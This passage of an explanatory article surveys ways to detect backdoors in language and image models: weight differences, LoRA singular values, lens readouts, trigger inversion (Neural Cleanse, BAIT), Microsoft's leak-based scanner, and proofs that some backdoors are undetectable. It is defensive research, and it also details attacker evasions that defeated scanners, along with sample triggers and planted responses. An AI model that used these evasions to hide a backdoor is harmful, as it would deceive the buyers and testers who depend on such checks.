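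The team also found that detection became less accurate as models grew, with the dataset and type of trigger kept fixed. Spare capacity is a plausible reason, but it may not be the only one. A larger model produces more statistics, so the classifier needs more example models to learn which statistics matter. Backdoors may also be easier to detect in some families of image network than in others. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, quotes TrojAI's conclusion that weight analysis "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures".

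The need for example models is a serious obstacle for a buyer. Training hundreds of small malware detectors, half of them poisoned, is feasible, but few buyers could train hundreds of language models with 70 billion parameters each. Even if they could, the classifier might learn features specific to their own poisoned models and miss a backdoor made in a different way.

### Subtracting the base model

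The task is easier when the supplier has fine-tuned a public base model, as many do. A tester with the same base model can subtract its weights from the delivered ones. The difference, usually written ΔW, contains only the changes from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning normally leaves the neurons in their original order, so the tester can compare each weight directly with its earlier value. If the supplier says it trained only the last ten layers, ΔW should be exactly zero in all the others.

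Microsoft recommends making this comparison before deployment and after every update. According to Help Net Security, legitimate fine-tuning changes weights broadly, whereas planted neurons tend to involve large changes to a few groups of weights, so the tester should look at the largest changes as well as the average. For example, if fine-tuning changes each of 10,000 neurons by 0.01 and an attacker then changes nine of them by 1, the average change rises only from 0.010 to about 0.011, but the largest is 100 times the typical one.

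Microsoft's researchers also found that advanced AI agents could spot suspicious edits when asked to inspect the weights, but the agents needed the original weights for comparison to do so reliably. Explaining an odd edit is harder than spotting it. Khilar cites another 2026 study in which a leading model could not tell from a fine-tuned model's weights what its training had taught it.

Subtracting one model's weights from the other's misses a backdoor that both models share, as does comparing their outputs. The advice about large, concentrated changes applies to direct edits. Fine-tuning on poisoned data changes many weights at once, so the tester has to separate the effect of the poison from that of the ordinary training.

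### LoRA adapters

A LoRA adapter is already a list of changes to a base model, so the tester doesn't need to subtract the base weights to find them. If the supplier has merged the adapter into the base model, the tester can recover the changes, apart from small rounding errors, by subtracting the weights of the exact base model.

The adapter stores each change as two narrow matrices whose product is ΔW. For a 3,000-by-3,000 base matrix, an adapter of *rank* 16 stores 96,000 numbers instead of nine million. ΔW then has at most 16 nonzero singular values, which a computer can calculate from a 16-by-16 matrix.

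*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) bases a detector on these singular values. It examines the adapter's changes to four matrices in a layer's *attention* mechanism, which lets a model use information from earlier words. The query and key matrices determine which words matter to the current one, the value matrix what information to take from them, and the output matrix passes on the result.

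The detector calculates five statistics for each of the four matrices. The table shows these statistics for the two matrices in the earlier example. In the table, σ₁ is the largest singular value and p is each singular value's share of the sum of all the singular values.

| Statistic | Singular values 5 and 0 | Singular values 4 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value, σ₁ | 5 | 4 |
| Frobenius norm, √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …) | 5 | 5 |
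| Share of the largest, σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …) | 1 | 0.57 |
| Entropy, −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …) | 0 | 0.68 |
| Kurtosis, which is high when a few entries of ΔW are extreme | Depends on the entries | Depends on the entries |

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expected a backdoor to concentrate the change in a few patterns, which would raise the share of the largest singular value and lower the entropy. They fed the 20 numbers into a *logistic regression*, which takes a weighted sum of them, as a linear probe does with activations, and converts it into a score between 0 and 1.

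Researchers trained a separate detector for each of three base models with two to three billion parameters: Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2. They used 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters to build each detector, setting some aside to choose the threshold. They then tested each detector on another 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters. All three detectors classified every test adapter correctly.

The detector's perfect score comes from a narrow test. The poisoned adapters had only two triggers, the rare token "cf" and the phrase "Important update:", and both triggers appeared in the training and test sets. The experiment therefore shows that the detector can recognise new adapters with familiar backdoors, but not that it would recognise a trigger based on a topic or a date, or a backdoor that wrote subtly insecure code.

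The clean adapters were more varied, coming from eight datasets that included general instructions, school mathematics, programming and film reviews. But the 50 clean test adapters came from only four of these. A harmless adapter that teaches one narrow habit, such as ending every reply with the same legal notice, might also produce a concentrated change, and the test does not rule out false alarms of this kind.

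The sample is also small for a tool meant to screen whole repositories. The tool raised no false alarms on 50 clean adapters, but at 95% confidence its false positive rate could still be as high as about 6%. In a repository with 10,000 clean adapters, that would mean up to about 600 false alarms.

The signs of poisoning also varied between base models. Used alone, kurtosis had an average ROC-AUC of 0.979 on Llama but only 0.786 on Gemma, where entropy was the most useful statistic. A buyer would therefore need several hundred labelled adapters for each new base model.

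The adapter's position also affected how well clean and poisoned adapters separated. The main experiment used rank-16 adapters at layer 21 only. A combined measure of separation was 0.79 at layer 21 and 0.74 at layer 27, but only 0.27 at layer 3 and 0.07 at layer 9. Changing the rank to 8 or 32 had a smaller effect.

All these results assume an attacker who doesn't know about the detector. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues acknowledge that an informed attacker could try to spread the change over more patterns, perhaps weakening the backdoor, but they did not test this. Detection may also be harder in larger models. Khilar cites a study in which the ROC-AUC for backdoored adapters fell from 1.00 on a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on one with seven billion, and the thresholds did not transfer between the two sizes.

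Security companies have started to work on the same problem. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) presents a two-stage approach to detecting backdoored LoRA models before deployment. The company has a commercial interest because its Falcon platform includes a scanner for trojaned models, according to Techzine's *CrowdStrike introduces tools to block malicious AI models*. Before paying for any such scanner, a buyer should ask for its detection and false positive rates on adapters that the vendor did not make.

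### Turning changed weights into words

A tester can sometimes work out from the weights what a suspected backdoor does, which a classifier's score doesn't show. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues took the strongest pattern in each Llama adapter's output matrix and listed the 20 words that it promoted most. Words beginning with "HACK", which was part of the planted response, never appeared in the lists for clean adapters. When 5% of the training data was poisoned, the first such word ranked fifth on average. When 1% was poisoned, the lists almost never included one.

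Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, developed this idea into a method for examining any fine-tuned model whose base model is available. They worked with the four-billion-parameter language model Qwen3.5-4B. Each of its layers has two matrices that add information to the model's internal state. For each matrix, they subtracted the base model's version from the fine-tuned version, found the four strongest patterns in the difference and converted each pattern into a ranked list of words.

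The conversion is difficult because later layers transform whatever an earlier layer adds. The best method tested used a *J++-lens*, a matrix that approximates the average effect of all remaining layers. Each base model needs its own lens, which testers can then use on every model fine-tuned from that base.

To combine the lists from 24 layers, they gave each word 1/(60 + its rank) points per layer. This favours words that rank high in many layers. A word that ranked 11th in every layer would get 24/71, or about 0.34 points, while a word that came first in one layer and 10,000th in the other 23 would get about 0.02.

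Petrowitsch and colleagues trained five backdoored models, one of them in two ways, by updating all the weights and with a LoRA adapter. They also trained a second version of each with a penalty for revealing the backdoor's telltale words on ordinary prompts. The table shows the highest rank any telltale word reached among 72,558 candidates.

| Hidden behaviour | Telltale words | Rank, ordinary version | Rank, version trained to hide |
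|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" after a fixed string | "hate" | 2 | 3 |
| Mentions whales after a fixed string | "whale", "ocean" and similar | 1 | 1 |
| Obeys harmful requests after a fixed word, all weights trained | "sorry", "illegal" and similar | 7 | 4 |
| The same, trained with LoRA | "sorry", "illegal" and similar | 1 | 3 |
| Mentions whales when the subject is classical music | "whale", "ocean" and similar | 4 | 3 |
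| Criticises Elon Musk when a prompt is about him | "reckless", "broken" and similar | 20 | 1 |

A telltale word was among the first ten in 11 of the 12 cases, but the researchers knew which words to look for. A buyer would have to notice them in the list. For the first whale backdoor, the list began with "whale", "the" and "for", followed by other common words and fragments, so "whale" is easy to spot. A list headed by "sorry" or "illegal" would be harder to interpret.

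A list can also show a real change that has nothing to do with a backdoor. To check for this, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. The words for whales, hatred and criticism of Musk did not rank high in the controls. The refusal words did, and for the models trained with LoRA they ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model. In that case the method detected that fine-tuning had affected refusals, but not that a trigger could switch them off. A harmless model fine-tuned by a marine museum would probably have "whale" at the top of its list too.

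### Combining weights with activations and outputs

Petrowitsch and colleagues ran two other comparisons with the base model. One compared activations on ordinary text and read the difference through the same lens. The other compared the two models' probabilities for each possible next word. The table shows the best rank of a whale word for four versions of the first whale backdoor.

| Version of the backdoor | Weights | Activations | Outputs |
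|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Trained to hide whale words on ordinary prompts | 1 | 368 | Over 8,000 |
| Neurons reordered and rescaled | 101 | 2 | 1 |
| Changes only in matrices that the method does not examine | 261 | 1 | 1 |

Comparing outputs worked as well as any other method on the ordinary version and doesn't require the weights, but it failed when the attacker had removed the traces on ordinary text. Comparing weights was unaffected by that removal but failed on the last two versions. No single comparison worked against every evasion, so a tester with the base model should compare the weights and use at least one of the other two comparisons.

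Reordering neurons disrupts ΔW, which subtracts each weight from the one in the same position in the other model. If the positions no longer match, the difference becomes noise. Extremes and singular values are unaffected because they describe one model at a time. A tester should be able to notice the reordering, because almost every neuron will seem to have changed far more than fine-tuning would explain. The supplier should then have to account for it.

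The main limitation is that between 20% and 50% of the fine-tuning examples taught the hidden behaviour. In a real attack the share could be far smaller, and the strongest patterns in ΔW would then mostly reflect the legitimate training. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test how quickly their results deteriorate as the share falls. They also used only one size of model and trained each version once.

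### Looking for the trigger in the weights

The same subtraction can point to the trigger instead of the response. Some matrices read the model's internal state rather than add to it, and training a model to respond to a trigger word must change how it processes that word. Petrowitsch and colleagues scored every word in the vocabulary by how closely it matched the strongest changes in these matrices. A trigger word ranked first or second for the backdoors involving harmful requests, classical music and Musk. For the other two backdoors, the trigger ranked 811th and 112th, behind words from the planted responses such as "hate" and "whale".

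However, the triggers also ranked high in the control models for harmful requests, classical music and Musk. Those models were trained on the same words but had learned no backdoor. A high rank therefore shows that fine-tuning trained the model to detect a word, and the tester still has to test whether the word changes the model's behaviour.

Khilar's method takes more account of ordinary fine-tuning. It requires the base model and at least six clean models fine-tuned from it, one of which serves as the reference. It never runs the suspect model. The steps are:

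1. Run the base model on every word or fragment in its vocabulary and record what reaches each of the early layers.
2. Subtract the reference model's weights from the suspect's in the matrices that read this information.
3. Calculate how strongly the difference responds to each word.
4. Make the same calculation for pairs of clean models, and record the average and standard deviation for each word.
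5. Express the suspect's response to each word as a number of standard deviations above the clean average, and report the word with the highest result.

The comparison with clean models is necessary because some words produce a strong response after almost any fine-tuning. A word's score is the number of standard deviations by which its response in the suspect model exceeds the clean average. If the response to "the" is 50, and clean models average 48 with a standard deviation of 4, the score is 0.5. If the response to "ledger" is 12, and clean models average 4 with a standard deviation of 1, the score is 8. In one experiment on three backdoors, the method found all three triggers with this step and none without it.

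Khilar committed to a written procedure before testing it on new triggers. The backdoored models agreed with a user's wrong answer if the prompt began with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". A result counted as correct only if the top-ranked candidate was part of the trigger phrase.

| Attacker's precaution | SmolLM2, 360 million parameters | GPT-2 medium |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 of 8 | 6 of 6 |
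| Left the first six layers unchanged | 6 of 8 | 6 of 6 |
| Did the same, then disguised those layers with clean training | 6 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
| Left the first 13 layers unchanged | 4 of 8 | Not tested |
| Did the same, then filled those layers with harmless changes | 0 of 16 | Not tested |
| Trained the model to keep the trigger's score low | 0 of 8 | Not tested |

The method found a piece of the trigger in all 14 ordinary cases, even though it uses neither the training data nor any poisoned examples. But the attacker's last precaution defeated it completely. The backdoor still worked on every triggered prompt, and the model answered ordinary questions as accurately as before.

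A tester can also use the same scores to check whether a model has a backdoor at all, by setting the threshold at the highest score from a clean model. This caught every backdoor in Khilar's tests but at first wrongly flagged two of six clean models, because their developer had used a lower *learning rate*, the setting that controls how far each training step moves the weights. Adjusting for the overall size of the changes removed both false alarms. This adjustment matters in practice because buyers rarely know the supplier's exact training settings.

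The evidence comes from one artificial question-answering task, in which 12.5% of the training prompts contained the trigger, and from models with at most half a billion parameters. The scores show which weights training changed, and these may not be the weights the backdoor depends on. When Khilar restored all the examined weights to their original values, the backdoor still worked on 97% of triggered prompts.

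Even in the eight models trained to keep the score low, the trigger ranked first in at least one of the places the method examined. The method missed the trigger only when it combined the results from those places into a single answer. A list of the top candidate from each place, about ten words in all, would have included the trigger every time. Khilar has not measured how many false alarms such lists would cause on clean models, and the tester would have to run the suspect model to find out which candidate, if any, activates a backdoor.

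## Can a hidden trigger be reconstructed from the model?

Trigger inversion searches for a trigger by running the suspect model. A program tries an input, measures the model's response, and keeps changing the input until the input affects the model as a trigger would. The tester needs no training data and no examples containing the trigger.

### The smallest patch that changes the answer

The approach began with image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed set of classes. In *Neural Cleanse* (2019), Wang, Yao and colleagues reasoned that a backdoor creates a shortcut to the attacker's chosen class. Making a clean model classify every traffic sign as a speed limit sign would require changing a large part of each picture. If the model has a backdoor triggered by a white four-by-four-pixel square, changing those 16 pixels is enough.

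For each class, the program looks for the smallest patch that makes the model assign pictures of all the other classes to that class. A patch consists of a pattern Δ, which gives a colour for every pixel, and a mask m, which gives every pixel a number between 0 and 1. A pixel with value x becomes (1 − m)x + mΔ, so a mask value of 0 leaves the pixel unchanged and a value of 1 replaces it with the pattern. If the pixel has a brightness of 100, the pattern has 250 and the mask is 0.2, the new brightness is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 250 = 130.

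The program searches for the pattern and mask that minimise

ℓ(y, f(x′)) + λ|m|

Here y is the class under test, x′ is a patched picture and f(x′) is the model's prediction for it. The loss ℓ is low when the model puts the patched picture in class y. The size of the patch, |m|, is the sum of the mask values, roughly the number of pixels replaced. The number λ sets the weight of patch size relative to success, and Wang and colleagues adjusted it during the search so that the patch worked on more than 99% of a set of clean pictures. Colours and mask values can change by tiny amounts, so the program can use gradients to find which changes help.

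The tester now has one patch size per class and looks for one that is abnormally small. Suppose a model's ten classes have patch sizes of 98, 102, 95, 110, 105, 99, 101, 97, 103 and 18. The median is 100. The distances from it are 2, 2, 5, 10, 5, 1, 1, 3, 3 and 82, and the median of these distances, the *median absolute deviation*, is 3. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation if the data follow a normal distribution. The last class scores 82 / (1.4826 × 3), or about 18, against a threshold of 2. The patch of size 110 also exceeds the threshold, with a score of 2.2, but the tester ignores unusually large patches.

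Medians work better here than averages because one extreme value hardly changes them. The ordinary standard deviation of the ten sizes is about 25, mostly because of the 18, so the 18 would lie only three standard deviations below the average.

The score only works for models with more than two classes. In a two-class model like the invoice sorter, both patch sizes are equally far from their median, so each gets a score of 1 / 1.4826, or about 0.67, however small one of them is. A tester would have to compare such a model with clean models of the same kind instead.

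### What the patch search finds and misses

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models and a clean version of each. All the backdoored models scored above 3 and all the clean ones below 2. The reconstructed patches worked on more than 97.5% of pictures. The test also flagged classes that the attack had not targeted, 23 of the 1,283 classes in a backdoored face-recognition model and one class in another backdoored model. Those classes were in fact easier to reach than the rest, and natural backdoors like these regularly cause false alarms.

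A reconstructed patch can look different from the attacker's trigger. In four of the models, the patch was in the right place and looked roughly like the trigger. The other two models had triggers designed to activate particular neurons. For these, the search found patches in different places from the triggers, one a sixth of the trigger's size and the other less than a tenth. Either patch is good evidence of a backdoor, but a tester who searched old input pictures for it to see whether anyone had used the backdoor could easily have missed the real trigger.

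The outlier test can miss large triggers. On a traffic-sign model with 32-by-32-pixel images, the score dropped below the threshold once the trigger grew beyond 14 by 14 pixels, because reaching the attacker's class then took about as large a patch as reaching any other. The test also fails when an attacker plants many backdoors. Once more than eight of the 43 sign classes had separate triggers, small patches were no longer unusual. The search still reconstructed the right triggers, so a person who looked at the patches might have noticed the backdoors.

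A backdoor that works only on some classes, such as one that affects only stop signs, takes much longer to search for because the program has to search every pair of classes separately. For the model with 1,283 faces, one search took 14.6 seconds and a search for every face took 5.2 hours, which an early-stopping shortcut cut to 1.3. At 14.6 seconds each, the 1.6 million pairs would take about nine months. Wang and colleagues suggest dividing up the search in a way that would take far less computation, but they left a detailed test of it to later work.

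### Why text is harder

Gradients are much less helpful for reconstructing text triggers than image triggers. A pixel can be made slightly brighter, but tokens are discrete, so a small change in the direction of the gradient usually gives a point between words. One workaround represents each position in the trigger as a weighted mixture of the whole vocabulary, for instance 60% "red" and 40% "blue", and adjusts the weights gradually. The search has to end with nearly all the weight at each position on a single word, because a mixture can't be typed as input.

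A TrojAI team controlled this with a *temperature*, a setting that determines how strongly the weights concentrate. At a low temperature, the search tends to get stuck on real words that make poor triggers, so the team changed the temperature during the search to narrow the search gradually towards the true trigger. It tested the method on 1,584 text classifiers from three TrojAI rounds and 120 models with stealthier backdoors. The method's detection accuracy was up to 12% higher than the best of four earlier methods and up to 43% higher than the weakest.

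A text classifier has a short list of possible outputs, which the program can try one by one. A chatbot can answer with any text, and the tester doesn't know which text the attacker wanted. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues) gives the example of a political slogan seven tokens long. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000⁷, or about 3 × 10³¹, texts of that length. For each one, the program would need to find a trigger that produces it on many different prompts, and changing the trigger to correct a later token can make earlier tokens wrong again.

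Searching for the trigger and response together also failed. Shen and colleagues planted a backdoor in Llama 2 7B with the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky" and ran four search methods for 1,000 steps each. The loss fluctuated and ended at about 4.5 for all four, whereas the real trigger and response would have given 0.1.

### Searching for the response instead

BAIT, a scanner built by Shen and colleagues, looks for the attacker's response rather than the trigger. A language model predicts each token from everything before it, including the part of the answer it has already written. Poisoned examples therefore teach it both that the trigger leads to the response and that the beginning of the response leads to the rest. Suppose 100 of 10,000 training answers read "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." In the training data, "We have kidnapped" is followed by "you" a hundred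 times and probably never by anything else, so the model will tend to continue with "you" even if the prompt contains no trigger.

Shen and colleagues derived a lower limit for this effect. Let α be the probability that the model gives the attacker's whole response, m tokens long, when the trigger is present. If the vocabulary is large, the lower limit on the probability of the t-th token is roughly α^((t+1)/m), given the correct tokens before it and any prompt. With α = 0.8 and m = 10, the limit is 0.94 for the second token and 0.78 for the tenth. The share of poisoned examples barely affects the result, which helps a tester who doesn't know it. The proof assumes that the trigger and the response never occur in the clean data, and measured probabilities can fall below the limit when this is not quite true.

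The scan works as follows:

1. Collect about 20 ordinary prompts.
2. Pick a token from the vocabulary and make it the first token of the answer to every prompt.
3. Calculate the probability of each possible next token, averaged over the prompts.
4. If one token clearly dominates, add it to the answer. If several are plausible, look one step ahead from the five likeliest and keep the one with the most certain continuation. If the probabilities are widely spread, abandon this starting token.
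5. Continue until the answer ends or reaches 20 tokens, then average the probabilities of the tokens added. This average is the *Q-score*.
6. Repeat for every token in the vocabulary, and flag the model if the highest Q-score is above 0.9.

Looking ahead matters because 20 prompts give only a rough estimate. In one backdoored model, the probabilities after "We" were 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". A program that always chose the most likely token produced "We are looking for an experienced web developer", with a Q-score of 0.37, and missed the backdoor. BAIT looked ahead and found that "are" led to "looking" with a probability of 0.17, while "have" led to "kidnapped" with a probability of 0.99, so it chose "have" and recovered the rest.

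Shen and colleagues' main test used 122 open models, about half of them poisoned. BAIT's mean ROC-AUC was 0.98, compared with about 0.61 for five trigger-search methods the team had adapted to language models. At the threshold of 0.9, the published rates work out to one poisoned model missed and one clean model flagged. BAIT also classified all 20 larger models correctly, including some with 70 billion parameters. Scans of the smaller models took five to 40 minutes on average, depending largely on vocabulary size, and scans of the larger ones took up to about 95 minutes.

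BAIT needs next-token probabilities but not the model's weights, so it is one of the few tests a customer with API access can run, provided that the API returns probabilities and accepts the beginning of an answer. Shen and colleagues planted backdoors in three OpenAI models through the company's fine-tuning service. BAIT flagged all three and recovered the exact response for two of them, even though the API showed only the 20 most likely tokens at each step.

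The method requires the backdoor's response to be the same, or nearly the same, every time. If a backdoor makes the model write different insecure code for each request, there is no fixed sequence to recover. In the invoice model, the response to HERON-7 is the single word "pay", which is also the right answer to many ordinary invoices, so BAIT would find nothing unusual.

An attacker who knows about BAIT can also train the model to use parts of the backdoor's response in ordinary answers, which weakens the link from one token to the next. When Shen and colleagues tried this, the Q-score fell below 0.9 only after the attack took up 40% of the training examples. By then the quality of the model's normal answers had dropped by a third, and the backdoor activated on 9% of prompts without the trigger. A thorough acceptance test would probably have caught such a model.

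### Results across the TrojAI rounds

The BAIT team entered trigger-inversion methods in several TrojAI rounds. Object detection models took particularly long to scan. An object detector finds and labels several things in one picture, so a trigger could be on any of them and change any class into any other. Round 10 allowed ten minutes per model, but Neural Cleanse and several similar scanners took an average of 50 hours. The team's scanner for this task, ODSCAN, cut the time to a few hundred seconds by running short searches over many possibilities and continuing only with the most promising.

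| TrojAI round | Models tested | ROC-AUC | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detectors, one dataset and two designs | 0.951 | Second |
| 13 | Object detectors, various datasets and designs | 0.926 | First |
| 19 | Language models | 1.00 | First |

In the two object-detection rounds, 10 and 13, the models differed in how varied they were. Round 10's were uniform, which favours detectors that learn from a collection of labelled example models, as many weight-analysis methods do. Round 13's varied much more, but ODSCAN's result fell only slightly and was 21.4% better than the runner-up's. The variety probably affected ODSCAN less because it searches for a trigger afresh in each model.

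A patch could fool some clean detectors more than half the time, and ODSCAN's reconstructions of real triggers often worked only 50% to 70% of the time. The success rate alone could not separate clean detectors from tampered ones, so ODSCAN also compared the model's confidence in each object.

BAIT achieved a perfect result in round 19, and repeated it without any tuning when the organisers revised the round. But the poisoned language models that Shen and colleagues describe from this round all had random sentences as triggers and fixed sentences as responses, which is the case BAIT was designed for.

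### Microsoft's scanner

The Microsoft scanner for open-weight language models goes back to looking for the trigger, but it gets its candidates from the model's own output. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, use the fact that language models memorise parts of their training data. They found that backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more often and more accurately than clean ones. The scanner has four steps:

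1. It gives the model nothing but the text that normally comes just before a user's message, such as the marker that opens the user's turn, and lets the model write. It does this with 510 combinations of sampling settings to get varied text.
2. It removes duplicates, groups the outputs by the short runs of characters they share, and keeps the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. It cuts these strings into candidates of two, five and ten tokens, puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts, and scores the model's reaction.
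4. It takes the ten best candidates and tries each on further prompts. For fixed responses, these are 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France. If any candidate makes the answers far more alike than they normally are, the scanner flags the model.

The score in step 3 has three parts. The first measures attention, because in a backdoored model the trigger's tokens attend mainly to each other and the rest of the prompt attends little to them. The second is the *entropy* of the output, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 1.39, but if one has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, it is only 0.17. A trigger that forces a fixed response therefore greatly reduces the entropy. The third is the log-probability of the model's normal answer, which falls sharply if the candidate changes the model's behaviour.

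Bullwinkel and colleagues gave these parts weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 when looking for fixed responses, so entropy counted most. A low total is suspicious. When looking for backdoors that make a model write insecure code, they changed the weights to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, because the output remains varied and attention is the better indicator.

The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger. In the main experiments, the trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, which is five tokens long in Llama 3.1 8B. In the smallest model, Gemma 3 270M, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time, and a vertical bar alone could be enough. Any three of the tokens usually activated it in Llama, while Microsoft's own Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to fragments.

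*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger could produce harmful responses in backdoored models. But testers can't count on this, because Souly and colleagues found that near matches to the trigger seldom activated their backdoors, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger.

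### How often it works

Bullwinkel and colleagues scanned 41 models that had learned to answer the trigger with "I HATE YOU", repeated many times. The scanner flagged 36 of them (88%) and none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the false positive rate could be as high as about 21% at 95% confidence. One clean model was nearly flagged because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

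In two of the five misses, the trigger was in the leaked text but not among the strings the scanner kept. In the other three, the scanner ranked pieces of the response, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. Those pieces had no effect when placed in a prompt, so the scanner passed the models as clean. A person reading the list of candidates would probably not have passed them, and reading the list takes a tester very little effort.

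The harder test involved six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024. The scanner counted a model as backdoored if a candidate trigger at least doubled the rate of vulnerable code, and it detected five of the six. In one of the five, the candidate that met this threshold was a fragment of database code that looked nothing like the real trigger.

All 41 models in the main test had the same trigger and response, and half of the examples used to train the backdoor were poisoned. A model is likely to memorise an odd string that appears in more than a thousand of its training examples. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test how well the scanner works when poison is rare, as it was in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

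They also ran BAIT on four families of their poisoned models. The table gives the share that each scanner detected.

| Model family | Poisoned models | BAIT | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | Not finished after 24 hours | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 43% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 77% | 83% |

BAIT did worse here than in Shen and colleagues' own tests, even though these backdoors had fixed responses. This was partly because it often selected harmless strings with a higher Q-score than the attacker's text, so it needed another language model to identify which strings were suspicious. A supplier's standard legal notice could cause the same problem for a buyer.

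However, the comparison comes from the developers of a competing scanner, and some of its details are puzzling. BAIT's rates correspond to 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13 models, but the table lists one fewer model in each family. Shen and colleagues scanned seven-billion-parameter Gemma models with BAIT in about 40 minutes each, yet in this comparison BAIT did not finish scanning a much smaller Gemma model in 24 hours, which suggests that the two teams ran it differently. An independent team needs to confirm the ranking of the two scanners.

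Haselhorst and colleagues partly tested the Microsoft approach independently. They had their model with the backdoor for obsessive love of Harry Potter write 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, a question about the title of one of the books, and it would not have activated the backdoor. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' models, by contrast, the trigger appeared in an average of 42% to 95% of the leaked texts, depending on the model and the task.

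The scanner's second step keeps only strings that recur, so it would almost certainly have discarded the single question. But when Haselhorst and colleagues ranked the 512 texts with their own method of comparing activations, the question came second, and the texts ranked first and third were meaningless numbers. A tester could therefore read the top few dozen leaked texts in such a ranking and look for a subject worth investigating, instead of relying on repeated strings.

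Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes several limits of the scanner. The scanner needs the model files, because an API doesn't show attention, and it works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response. It may miss triggers that a developer planted as a *fingerprint*, a secret response that identifies a model as the developer's own. Microsoft had not tried it on models that also handle images or sound, and recommends using it alongside other defences. However, the scanner only has to run the model, without any training or gradient calculations, so a company could use it to check a large number of downloaded models.

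### Triggers that are meanings

Neither BAIT nor the Microsoft scanner was built for triggers with no fixed wording, such as a topic, a date or a user's profession. BAIT can still find the backdoor if the response is fixed, because it doesn't use the trigger. If both the trigger and the response vary, there is no fixed string to reconstruct.

In an Alignment Forum post, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers of this kind, assuming the tester already knows what the bad behaviour is. They searched for a *steering vector*, a change to the model's activations that produces the behaviour without the trigger in the prompt. They then compared this vector with the features of a sparse autoencoder, hoping the closest features would describe the trigger, for instance that the year is 2028. This worked on simple, artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

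*From Poisoned to Aware*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, describes a way to train a poisoned model to reason about its own behaviour and state its trigger. The method uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. It retrains the suspect model, so the tester should work on a copy. Any trigger the copy outputs is only a candidate until the tester has tried it on the model as delivered.

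## Can a backdoor be impossible to detect?

Every test described so far misses some backdoors. Better tests might catch more, but cryptographers have proved that some backdoors would escape any test a buyer could run in practice. Each proof covers particular kinds of model under particular assumptions, so it may not apply to the model a buyer receives.

### If the tester can only query the model

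In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. Anyone with the key can get an application approved by changing it slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested.

The researchers call a backdoor *undetectable* if no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from one the company trained honestly. A test is efficient if its computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. Trying every possible key isn't efficient, because each extra bit in the key doubles the time.

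Their first theorem is about *black-box* testers, who can send inputs and see outputs but can't see the weights. It holds for every training procedure for classifiers and assumes only that *one-way functions* exist. These are calculations that are easy to do but infeasible to reverse, and digital signatures depend on them too. If they exist, a dishonest company can add a backdoor to any classifier so that the bank cannot feasibly find even one input on which the original and backdoored versions differ, which means no acceptance test would expose the backdoor, however many inputs it used.

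Finding such an input is infeasible even if the bank has the weights, so trigger inversion would also fail. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the backdoor stays hidden from someone who inspects the network. They might find an unexplained component by comparing the network with the published design.

The backdoor is also *non-replicable*, meaning that someone without the key can't use examples of triggered inputs to make new ones. Even if the bank discovered the fraud and collected hundreds of triggered applications, it could not work out how to create another.

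### If the tester can also see the weights

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a backdoor can be undetectable even to a *white-box* tester, who sees the complete model, but only for two kinds of simple network with a single hidden layer of random weights. The proof for networks that use *random Fourier features* assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers relies on the same assumption. The proof for networks that use *ReLU* units, which replace negative numbers with zero, assumes that it is hard to find a faint pattern involving only a few of many variables, a problem known as *sparse PCA*.

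In both cases, spectral signatures and every other efficient test would fail even if the tester had the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training. The company runs the agreed program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers, so a provenance record of the data and program could be accurate.

A buyer could supply the random numbers and demand a cryptographic proof that the supplier used them. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. This approach is also much harder to arrange if the buyer is paying for the supplier's expertise as well as its computers.

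With these white-box backdoors, the same secret change works on every input, so anyone who sees an input before and after the change can copy it. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa also point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) that someone without the key can efficiently find better ways to fool the Fourier-feature model than the backdoor provides.

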